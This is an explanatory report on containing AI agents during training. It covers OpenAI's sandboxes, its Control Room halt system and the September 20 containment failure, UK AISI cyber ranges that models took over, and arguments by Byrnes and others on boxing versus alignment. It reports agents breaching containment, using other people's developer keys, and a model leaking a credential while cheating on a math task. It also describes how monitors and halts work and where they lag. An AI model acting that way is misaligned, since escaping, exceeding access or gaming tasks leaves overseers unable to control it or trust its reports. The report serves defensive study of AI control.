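When the model writes and runs a program on a Linux system, the program starts inside a container, which limits the files and other programs it can access. If the task concerns one folder, the container can limit the program's file access to that folder.

Containers on the same machine normally share the operating system's core, called the kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can expose all of them. OpenAI places its containers inside lightweight virtual machines, each with its own kernel. Separate software isolates each virtual machine from the physical server. A program that escapes its container therefore doesn't automatically control the server.

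As the next barrier, firewalls limit which machines the servers can contact, and network and cloud settings cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI designed these controls so that an attacker who takes over one job or one supporting service still cannot reach the internet or other internal networks.

Several barriers help most when they fail for different reasons. If each of two barriers fails one time in 100, independently, both fail together one time in 10,000. If a shared mistake, such as the same wrong setting in both, also disables them together one time in 1,000, the combined failure rate rises to about one in 900, mostly because of the shared mistake.

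The environment still has some outside connections. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI needs them to collect performance data and logs and to check identities. Kitson reports that complete isolation is not yet feasible for this reason. Monitoring therefore conflicts with isolation to some extent, because it requires a connection to the agent's environment. Under Lampson's rule, OpenAI must either confine these services or trust them.

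### Shared services and standing privileges

In July, agents in thousands of separate sandboxes could exchange messages through a package store with a shared login. OpenAI has since removed shared services that might be vulnerable. This makes one agent's discovery less likely to reach the others, though it doesn't make any single sandbox harder to leave.

OpenAI also reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that an account keeps even when it doesn't need them. For example, a program that backs up files every Sunday might be able to read those files all week. An agent that took over the program on a Wednesday could read them too. If the permission exists only during the backup, the agent can't use it to read the files on Wednesday. The change limits the damage after a break-in, even if it doesn't prevent one.

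### The Control Room

In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that tracks, and can stop, the work its models do in research. It covers training, evaluations and data processing. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026) describes how Control Room stops a job.

An agent cannot choose its next action until the model produces more text. Each time a job requests text from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission. If a monitor finds a serious problem, it sends the job's ID to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The software then rejects the job's next request.

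Halting a job takes up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary copy of recent permissions to avoid looking them up every time. The job can keep running until that copy expires. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate.

OpenAI researchers write many different programs to run their experiments, and some might have no reliable stop function. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains that Control Room doesn't depend on those programs, because it acts where the model produces its output.

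If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room works again. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, but a fault in one system can then stop all frontier research. If Control Room worked 99.9% of the time, OpenAI would lose nearly nine hours of research a year. The default already applies to all frontier research, and 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI is extending it to other research jobs.

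A halt that takes 35 seconds is fast for one agent, but a large group can do a lot in that time. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical question about fluid flow. If each acted once every ten seconds, they could take 35,000 actions before a halt took full effect. Refusing the model's output also doesn't end a program that an agent has already started, so OpenAI still needs the sandbox to contain that program.

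### The September 20 failure

On September 20, an agent working on a training task that involved search asked an outside chatbot its research question. A configuration error had given the agent limited internet access. The direct harm appears to have been small, but the agent was supposed to have no outside contact.

According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes. The run should have stopped automatically, but it continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Stan connects the delay with proposals by US lawmakers for AI "kill switches", though OpenAI already had an automatic stop and it failed.

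The boundary did worse than the monitor in this incident. OpenAI had announced in August that its new controls should withstand a single compromised job or service, but one configuration error let this agent out. The delay in halting the agent then increased the possible loss.

OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until October 1. It fixed the error and added two independent layers of blocks. It also decided not to continue training the model involved. TechSpot reports that the company planned to start a new run with further alignment improvements.

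This response covered both factors in the breach formula. The new blocks lower *b*, and the new training is meant to lower *a*.

### Testing the boundary with OpenAI's own models

OpenAI then told its strongest models, including the unreleased GPT-6 Astra Cyber, to attack the rebuilt environment, a practice called red-teaming. The models used hundreds of billions of tokens in these tests. They found further weaknesses, including ways out of the virtual machines, routes to the internet and ways for isolated agents to communicate.

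OpenAI uses these results to repair the boundary. Engineers fix the flaws that the agents find, and the agents attack again. Some of the flaws were in open-source software that many other organisations use, so OpenAI sent fixes to the Linux kernel and to gVisor, Kata Containers and Docker's Moby, which are used to run programs in isolation. It also built detectors for covert communication, which offer some protection where a covert channel is impractical to close.

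Testing continues now that training has resumed. In November, OpenAI announced another round in which researchers from the outside security firm Cathedral will use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses. Outsiders may find mistakes that the system's builders would overlook.

OpenAI gave the agents hints in most of the tests of communication between isolated machines, and some commentators quoted by 虎嗅网 objected that this made the attacks too easy. But a developer testing a boundary has good reason to give hints, because an agent's failure is more reassuring if it had help. A success with hints doesn't show how often an agent would succeed alone.

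Repeated failures can put a limit on *b*, just as test runs without an incident can put a limit on *a*. But the limit on *b* applies only to attackers like the ones tested, and a model in training may become more capable than any of them while it is inside the boundary. Testing therefore has to continue during the training run, using the newest version of the model.

OpenAI says its monitors currently catch every attempt to get past the boundary, but it expects stronger models may find unknown weaknesses. The red-team agents had instructions to attack, so they had no obvious reason to hide what they were doing. A model trying to escape unnoticed might be harder to catch.

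### What the rebuilding cost

The costs fall into two groups. Most came from repairing and testing the environment, while the computing overhead pays for monitoring.

| Cost | Size | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in RL on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on August 18 | Strengthening and testing the environment, and extending monitoring |
| Largest planned frontier RL run held back | No end date given in August | Smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards |
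| Moving research jobs to the new environment one by one | A significant number still paused on August 18 | Isolation |
| Pause after the September failure | September 20 to October 1 | Repairing and testing the boundary |
| Monitoring | Roughly 20% of the computing used to run the monitored models | Detection |

The two pauses total about 25 days. By comparison, Raschka measured a 93-day gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight model. The pauses did not necessarily delay OpenAI's releases by 25 days, since they covered different work and other research continued.

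Moving the jobs took longer than the August pause. Immediately after the July breach, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from doing any research in which they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then examined each job to decide whether it could resume. Safety and alignment work moved first, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. That order reduced the harm to safety research, which also depends on running the strongest models.

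Training without the live web has drawbacks that are harder to measure. Stored pages go out of date, and a model can follow a link only if the collection contains the page it leads to. To practise booking a train or filling in a form, the model needs a site that responds, so someone has to build a working copy. Live sites also change their layout, stop working and block automated visitors. A model that has seldom encountered these problems in training may handle them badly for its first users.

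Offline training may also affect alignment. Anthropic suspects that Mythos 5 learned from flawed training tasks to assume its surroundings were simulated when it was unsure. A model that practises only on stored pages could learn a similar habit, because nothing it does there affects a real person. There is no evidence that this has happened at OpenAI, but the possibility is a reason to test how offline-trained models behave on real sites. Offline training also has advantages, since a model practising on stored pages cannot send a false tip to the police, and researchers can repeat a task with exactly the same pages.

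OpenAI has also argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It wants developers to agree on thresholds and to show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before going further. OpenAI has not yet said where the first threshold should be or how a company would pass it.

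### The monitoring overhead

The 20% figure covers a series of detectors, not the isolation itself. The first detector examines the model's internal activity for every token it produces. It passes anything worrying to more powerful systems that require more computation. These examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events, looking for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

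OpenAI would still need this extra computing with a perfect sandbox if it wanted to know what its models were doing. Inference is the computing used to run a model, and the percentage applies only to the inference that OpenAI monitors. If monitored inference took up 60% of a training run's computing, monitoring would add about 12% to the total. OpenAI notes that the amount of extra computing varies substantially between jobs.

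eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company does not plan to charge customers directly for the monitoring. The article expects it to reduce profits and make it harder for new companies to build frontier models. Smaller developers would feel this most, since they have less computing power to spare.

### Safety cases for training

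On September 28, while training was still paused, OpenAI published guidelines for deciding whether a run should continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the run's risks are acceptable.

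Engineers in other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's proposal applies safety cases earlier, to training, because a model can now do harm before anyone decides to release it.

A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that people can check. The simplified example below shows what a case for the September run might have looked like and which parts would have failed.

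| Claim | Possible evidence | What happened on September 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot reach the internet | Failed attacks by red-team agents | It had limited access through a configuration error |
| A monitor will notice if it does | Alerts during planned tests | The alert came within 15 minutes |
| The run will then stop quickly | Regular tests of the stop function | The automatic stop failed |
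| The model will not misuse an opening | Alignment tests | It contacted an outside chatbot |

The table also shows why each claim needs its own evidence. A developer who had tested only the monitor would have seen good results but still drawn the wrong conclusion about the run.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four types. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures are strong enough to prevent one, or that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers. As models get better at hacking, it becomes harder to argue that they are unable to do serious harm, so developers depend more on control, which includes containment and monitoring, and on trustworthiness, which is the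 aim of alignment.

OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. Investigations matter because an incident can disprove a claim that earlier tests supported. In September, OpenAI disclosed that an internal model had published a researcher's access credential while trying to cheat on a mathematical task. In another case, agents used other people's developer keys to get data from the US Census Bureau. 日本時事新聞 reports that any OpenAI employee can now propose an incident for publication, and that an internal safety group settles disagreements among staff.

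OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they are not yet as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. It attributes this to the new and complex behaviour that appears at each level of capability. An aircraft maker can test a wing and build many more to the same design, but developers train each new model to do things the last one could not.

### How the balance changes before release

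OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's development and use into three stages, which are research, use by staff and public release. Before a model moves to the next stage, OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards. The company can stop training or cancel a release if the evidence is insufficient.

During research, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring. It says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, citing the models' unfinished safety training, very large experiments, and the number of actions that no person checks. Alignment still has a role at this stage. Since August, OpenAI has required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It has also improved the systems that reward its models, so that these systems detect and discourage unsafe behaviour more reliably, and trained the models to be more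 honest about what they have done.

Containment isn't enough on its own either. OpenAI concluded this about highly capable models from the July breach, and in September even the rebuilt boundary turned out to have a simple mistake in it. A well-aligned model is less likely to exploit such a mistake, and a good boundary gives developers time to find out whether the model is well aligned.

Containment also has to weaken as a model becomes useful. When OpenAI's staff start using a new model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk, and from then on relies more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. Staff who use Codex must normally have Auto-review switched on, and monitors look especially for data leaving the company. Before a public release, OpenAI has outside experts test its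 most capable models, and afterwards it also investigates suspicious users.

The hardest decision is whether to let a model leave the offline environment. Beforehand, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions, and replays records of real Codex sessions to see how it behaves. OpenAI has to use these tests to predict what the model will do with live access before it has had any.

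## The UK's hardened test networks and the growth of attack skill

How long a boundary holds depends on the skill of whoever attacks it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured that skill repeatedly during 2026 by telling AI models to take over simulated company networks. As models succeeded, the institute built harder networks. The results partly test an old claim in AI safety that no container will hold a capable enough system.

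### What a cyber range measures

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. AISI builds its ranges from machines, services and vulnerabilities, which experts usually arrange into a chain of steps. The attacker starts with a connection to the network and tries to gain control of it.

A capture-the-flag exercise tests one skill at a time. In a range, a model must find the machines, get into one, use what it learns there to reach the next, and recover when something fails. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 such steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network is small and weakly defended, and its designers built in a route for the attacker to find.

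In the breach formula, a range measures something close to *b*, the chance that an attempt succeeds. It gives no information about *a*, because testers tell the models to attack.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it averaged 22 of the range's 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial equipment, after getting stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version finished both ranges in May.

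AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that its defences include separate corporate, management and research systems, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software on the machines that looks for attacks. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. This time AISI did not plant an attack route. The models had one objective, to gain administrative control of the research systems, and AISI gave them no hints.

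| Range | Model | Successful runs | Median time and cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours, $429 |
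| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer Mythos Preview was better at The Last Ones. The Zero Energy results are much clearer, because 12 successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, who had expected the range to last "a lot longer".

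The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones, so Zero Energy's stronger defences probably explain why it failed there. Those defences stopped Sol, which was released in July, but failed every time against a model that AISI tested in mid-November. A developer who had tested this boundary only with Sol would have seen it hold every time and would have badly misestimated *b* for the next model. OpenAI addresses this problem by testing continuously with its newest models.

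The two Astra models also attacked in a way that AISI had not seen before in its ranges. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Blocking known techniques in advance gives less protection against an attacker who does original research.

The low price also makes spending caps less effective. A typical run costs $168, so $10,000 pays for about 60 attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50, so a cap would have to be very tight to stop an agent this capable, and it would also stop a lot of ordinary work.

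### How far the results apply

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not show what the public could do with them. This caveat matters less for a developer's own research, where models can also run without such safeguards. OpenAI's test agents, for example, had no hacking classifiers when they reached Hugging Face.

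A more important limitation is that the network had automated protection but no security staff, and no AI system was responding to alerts. AISI therefore cannot say whether the models would have avoided detection. Faster models leave defenders less time to notice them, even if they are no better at hiding. If, for example, defenders had a 10% chance of noticing an intruder in any given hour, an attack lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would go unnoticed about 1% of the time. The figure would be about 20% at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, and 57% for its fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

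A setup error also let the models reach some internal systems directly, although they still had no login. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) compares this to an attacker who already has a foothold. The error makes the result weaker evidence about break-ins from outside. But an agent working inside a company already has a foothold, so the accidental test may be more relevant to misaligned agents. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

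The range also differed from most real networks in other ways. It was small and had no cloud services or real users, so an attacker had fewer ways in but also less to search. The software lacked recent security fixes, and AISI had turned off one Windows protection because it worked badly in the simulation.

Tests on real software and hardware show that GPT-6 Astra still has limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39% success rate on hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the most difficult ones. However, AISI regards the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because larger budgets, better supporting software or a human partner could improve them.

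### The sealed question-answering AI

People worried about containing AI long before any model could attack a network. They argued that every boundary people build has some weakness that a skilled enough attacker can find. Since AI systems may keep getting more skilled, they concluded that a boundary that holds today will fail against some later system.

One proposed solution was to let the system act on the world only by answering questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined this design, which they called an Oracle AI, in *Thinking Inside the Box*. Operators would physically isolate the Oracle. They could also reset it after each answer, so that it could not learn about the people asking over time, or have several Oracles check one another's answers.

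"Thinking Inside the Box" (2012) concluded that an Oracle, an AI confined to answering questions, might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous. One danger is that an Oracle that cannot break out of its container might persuade someone to open it. In informal games that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began in 2002, a person playing the AI sometimes talked a person playing the guard into releasing it. Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so the games are weak evidence, but they show why a text connection counts as part of the boundary.

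### Byrnes's case against safety without alignment

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asks whether a system can be safe if its motives are not what its designers intended. He thinks people who really tried could build a leakproof container for it, with airtight seals and shielding against radio signals.

He objects that people build an AI to use it. If nobody ever reads its output, it is safe but worthless. Once people act on its output, it affects the outside world through them. For example, a sealed AI might write control software for a water company. If engineers install the software, the AI has affected the water supply without leaving its container.

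Byrnes finds similar problems with other ways to get safety without alignment. Developers could keep an AI ignorant of humans so that it would not try to manipulate them, but it might infer that somebody had built it, and he doubts it would be very useful. They could restrict it to low-impact actions, but he sees no way to do this except through the AI's motives, which would require alignment. A tool with no aims of its own might be safer, but he expects it to be too weak. He concludes that all these options are either implausible or so restrictive that they amount to not building the system.

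Much of this depends on how powerful the AI has to be. Byrnes assumes that another group will eventually build a dangerous system, so a contained one is worthwhile only if it can help deal with that threat. A company that wants an agent to process invoices can accept far tighter limits. Byrnes is also writing about hypothetical AI that works like a human brain. In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research argued that developers could get valuable work from an untrusted model by restricting its output, for example to source code, and checking it with weaker but more trustworthy models. Byrnes is sceptical, largely because he thinks their case depends on the AI being a language model. The agents in the 2026 incidents were language models, so his objection applies less to them.

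He supports containment, especially early in training, when a system's motives are still changing. He describes a race to improve those motives before the system escapes. He also wants secure sandboxes to be convenient, so that developers choose them over less secure ones. The habit of switching off permission prompts suggests he is right to worry about this.

### How much an answer can carry

Lampson's idea of limiting how much information can leak also applies to an AI's answers. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which leaves the AI little room to hide anything. A false "yes" about a bridge's safety could still kill people, though. A 2,000-line program can contain several hundred thousand bits, and a deliberate flaw might need only a few of them. Longer answers are usually more useful, so a lower limit makes the AI less valuable.

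Checking can weaken that link when an answer is easier to check than to find. A formal proof may be very long, but a small program can verify every step and will reject a false proof, however persuasive its author is. This works only for answers that a program can check. No program can confirm that a business strategy is sound or that a summary includes everything important.

Text can also affect other AI systems that read it. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, mentions evidence from OpenAI that models will pass hidden, self-copying instructions to other models. He had seen no case outside a laboratory. Still, a sealed AI whose answers go straight to other agents has a more direct channel to the world than one whose answers are read only by a person.

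### Defenders with the same models

One reply to the old argument is that defenders can use the same models. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several leading models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of AISI's own research platform, and they found and fixed several real problems. On a larger scale, Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month.

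This helps if the defender goes first and searches thoroughly. Suppose a system has 20 flaws, and one search with a given model has a 50% chance of finding each. If the defender searches once and fixes everything found, an attacker who then searches once has a 99.7% chance of finding a flaw that the defender missed. If the defender searches ten times first, the attacker's chance falls to about 1%, or about 2% if the attacker also searches ten times.

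The calculation treats every search as independent and every flaw as equally hard to find. In practice, a given model cannot find some flaws however often it searches, and a stronger model may find them immediately. GPT-5.6 Sol never found a complete route through Zero Energy, so a defender relying on Sol could have searched many times and felt safe. Defenders therefore need models at least as good as the attacker's, and they need them before the attacker has them.

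Defenders also have to fix what they find. A senior NCSC official argues that they cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes a machine, but a defender who lets one change a hospital's network has to be sure that the hospital keeps working. Finding flaws faster also does little for organisations that have not repaired the known ones. In November the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

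Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, writes that when OpenAI rebuilt its package store in early July, it did not patch a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. OpenAI had some of the world's best models for finding flaws, but it didn't need them to find this one. Green presents himself as a referee of other people's arguments, and his example counts against the defender's reply in cases where the delay is in installing fixes.

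### Proving that software has no flaws

A defender could also avoid the race by proving that the flaws aren't there. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that a program follows its specification for every possible input, not just the inputs that somebody tested.

The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel that controls which program may use which part of a computer's memory. A flaw in it could let a contained program reach everything else. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that seL4's code follows its specification. The proof rules out common kinds of mistakes, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. While writing the proof, they found 144 bugs in code they had already tested.

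The original proof assumed that the hardware, the start-up code, a small amount of low-level code and the compiler, which translates the program for the processor, all worked correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. Another proof covered the flow of information between programs, but not Lampson's timing channels. A proof about the kernel's code also cannot rule out hardware faults such as Meltdown, announced in 2018, which let ordinary programs on many processors read memory the kernel was supposed to protect.

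The specification also has to describe what people want. A verified kernel will still let an agent access the payroll files if an administrator has given it permission.

The method takes so much labor that it has been limited to small systems. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code, including the time to develop tools. The Linux kernel has more than 30 million lines. At the same rate, a proof for it would take about 70,000 person-years, and programmers would keep changing the code in the meantime.

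Verification is more practical for a small kernel that separates larger, unverified programs. In a US military research programme, an unmanned helicopter's computer ran seL4, a verified kernel of this kind, and attackers given full control of one program could not break out of it. The attackers were human experts rather than 2026 AI models, but the kernel's proof does not depend on who is attacking. A standard virtual machine relies on a lot of unverified software. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, the security expert Schneier (2026) quotes a test whose author concluded that such a machine is not enough to hold an agent skilled at hacking.

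AI may make proofs much easier to produce. Researchers have used AI agents to write a specification and a proof for PocketFlow, a very small framework for running agents. The guarantee covers the kinds of action the framework allows, and it holds however capable the model inside is. The researchers restricted the information the agents could use so that the specification would not simply restate the code, which would have made the proof empty. A proof checker can reject a false step, but people still have to judge whether the specification forbids the right things.

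### Physical disconnection

Removing a machine's network hardware prevents every attack that needs a network, including attacks nobody has thought of. This works even if the defender hasn't found or fixed any flaws in the software.

Disconnecting a computer from networks still leaves other routes in and out. People bring software in and take results out, and the Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, reached disconnected machines at an Iranian nuclear plant on portable drives. A computer's components also give off faint radio signals, which is why Byrnes's ideal container includes shielding. Disconnection also prevents agents from doing most of the work that companies want them to do.

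James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist who directs the Berkman Klein Center, and his colleagues Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali proposed Guillotine, a system for running powerful models (Berkman Klein Center, 2025). It would have no outside network connection, use hardware to enforce its limits, and include fail-safes like those at nuclear power plants.

In *When AI goes rogue*, an August 2026 Harvard Gazette interview, Mickens argued for new hardware and software to make escapes harder. Only a year earlier, he had heard critics dismiss the problem as science fiction. He also said that guaranteeing a model's alignment in every situation remains an open problem, which is a reason to contain models as well as align them. Byrnes doubts that containment can replace alignment. The two positions are compatible, but they lead to different priorities for a developer with limited time.

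Mickens is less confident that companies will use the tools researchers build. On this view, stronger containers help only if somebody can make developers use them. The public cannot fully check companies' accounts of their own incidents, and he wants more outside insight into what goes wrong and who is responsible. He favours regulation, but thinks society has not yet agreed on how much speed to give up for safety.

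### Withheld permission and missing access

The old argument is stronger against limits that depend on a defender's skill than against limits that work because the model never had access. Most real limits combine the two.

| Limit | What it depends on | What a more skilled attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| A patched company network | Defenders finding and fixing flaws first | More flaws, found faster |
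| A standard virtual machine | No serious flaw in a large body of software | A better chance of getting out |
| A formally verified kernel | The proof's assumptions and a good specification | Only what the assumptions leave out |
| A password that was never on the machine | No other copy within reach | Nothing on that machine, but perhaps a copy elsewhere |
| No network hardware | Nobody connecting the machine or carrying data across | Influence through people and output |

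Zero Energy shows why refusing permission is not enough to put a limit in the lower part of the table. The models started without a login, and nobody granted them access to the research systems. But the network contained administrator accounts and connections for the company's own staff, so a route existed, and software had to keep the models off it. If the research systems had been on a network with no connection to the rest, the models could not have reached them with the same skill, but staff would have had to carry files between the two.

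The NCSC's advice after the test includes both kinds of limit. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC told organisations to install fixes within hours and to reduce what they expose to the internet. An organisation has to patch each new flaw before attackers exploit it, but a remote attacker can't directly reach a server that has been taken off the internet, even if it is unpatched.

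Someone still has to check that the agent lacks the access, before it starts and after every change to the system. Anthropic overlooked an open connection in its hacking tests, and AISI made a setup error in a network that experts had designed and reviewed for security.
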